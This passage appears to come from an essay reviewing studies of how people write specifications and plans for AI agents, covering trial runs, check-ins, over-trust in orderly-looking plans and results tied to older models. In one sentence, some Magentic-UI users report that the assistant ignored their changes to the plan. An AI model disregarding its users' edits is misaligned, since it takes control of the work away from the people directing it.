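Planning first requires people to describe a result before any of it exists, but they may not know what they want until they see a version they dislike.

The software engineers, designers and researchers in Petridis and colleagues' study ran into this problem despite their long experience with AI tools. Each picked a project that would take months, such as building a gesture-controlled musical instrument or planning a home renovation. They then had 20 minutes to write it up for an AI and 20 minutes to write it up for a new colleague.

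Participants wrote about twice as much for the AI as for colleagues, averaging 346 words against 175. They usually explained the project's purpose to both, but they let colleagues decide how to do the work and used the extra words to tell the AI how to do it. All 16 participants specified the AI's outputs in detail, and one demanded a score from 0 to 100 for how original a piece of research was. Eight listed the sources the AI should use, and seven set rules for when it should stop and report.

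Participants filled the AI's instructions with execution detail, even though a principal usually knows less about execution than the agent does. They didn't trust the AI to draw the right conclusions from the purpose alone. One engineer worried that an AI told to use a database would pick a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, but he expected a human colleague to see that the project needed something simple.

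Several participants disliked what they had written. One felt that a list of instructions for an AI was worryingly final, so she added points where the AI had to get her approval. Another compared the wait for results to steering a rover on Mars, where a wrong command takes 18 minutes to arrive. These participants wanted an AI that would help them write the specification, question it, and point out what they hadn't decided. One said that people often don't know clearly what they want at the start.

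Petridis and colleagues respond to this with rough drafts, test runs and check-ins. For example, an AI asked to review the research on a subject could first show the user a list of themes to settle the scope, or one finished paragraph to settle the tone. It could then carry out the whole review with only a few papers. The user might discover that the AI can't open an important online library, or that it goes from collecting papers to writing an outline without working out themes. She can recognise these problems when she sees them, even though she would have found them hard to predict.

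One participant in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment also proposed a cycle of planning, testing, watching and planning again. This person had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", but later saw that a couple of them needed another look. AMBIPOM's users worked in roughly this way when they had the choice. Ten of the 13 preferred to read and repair a plan before running it, and three ran it early to see what broke. Both groups then alternated between editing and running the plan. Most of Magentic-UI's users changed something about the plan during the work, though some complained that the assistant ignored their changes.

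People evidently want to revise plans as they go. None of these studies compared a trial run with a careful plan, so it is unknown whether a trial run produces better results. Petridis and colleagues didn't run any of the projects, and they offer their three devices as proposals for designers.

Trials may also disappoint because people can look at a result and miss what is wrong with it. When the Plan-Then-Execute assistant planned the trip to Japan with no human involvement, at least 57 percent of participants trusted its work although the itinerary didn't fit the request. A trial run would have shown them the same mistake, and many would presumably have missed it again.

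A small trial can also miss a rare problem. Suppose one in every 100 meetings in the old scheduling application has a guest list that breaks the agent's method. If the agent tries the method on 20 meetings chosen at random, the chance that none has the problem is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. With 200 meetings, that chance falls to about 13 percent. The manager would learn much about ordinary meetings from the smaller trial, but she shouldn't take its success as proof that the method works.

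The first draft people see may limit what they go on to imagine. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the AI mark its uncertainties on the draft and mention alternatives. Some actions also can't be tried out first. An agent can test a database change on a copy, but it can't see how a large customer reacts to an email without sending it.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to plans that people have to finish before work starts and can't reopen. The currency chore used such a plan, so participants who watched the assistant work had no way to add the missing exchange. The objection applies less to a partial plan, in which the parties settle what they will try first and when they will decide the rest.

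### Results that depend on older models

All the systems that people tried in these studies ran on models that are now out of date. Plan-Then-Execute used GPT-3.5-turbo, which often failed even with a good plan. The researchers gave full marks to the plans for 717 chores, but 235 of those chores still went wrong. In nearly half of the failures, the assistant filled in a detail incorrectly, and in nearly half it produced no usable action. Current models would make far fewer such mistakes, so people would probably gain less from checking every action. A stronger model might also detect that a step contained two exchanges, or work around a detail that a user had deleted. The percentages in that experiment are therefore a poor guide to current assistants.

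The 2026 study by He, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the planner and a smaller version of it for the agents. Their test of broken plans depends heavily on how well that model handles a partial view, so a better model might close some of the gap.

The gains in Magentic-UI's simulation probably depend mostly on the model. GPT-4o started at 30 percent on GAIA, which left plenty of room for a helper to improve its score. When Mozannar and colleagues compared their system with others in July 2025, the best systems already scored close to 80 percent without help, though on a different set of GAIA questions. A simulated user with o4-mini's abilities would have much less room to improve those scores.

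The long specifications in Petridis and colleagues' study reflect what experienced users believed about AI in 2025. The researchers expect some of the step-by-step instruction to become unnecessary as systems get better at inferring what people want. Since nobody gave the specifications to an AI, the extra instructions may already have been unnecessary when participants wrote them.

The findings about people are likely to hold for longer. Participants trusted plans that looked orderly, and checked less as they grew tired. Better models write more convincing plans and make fewer mistakes, so people get less practice at finding the mistakes that remain. Even a better model has to ask where the visitor to the aquarium lives, unless somebody gives it access to a record that includes this.
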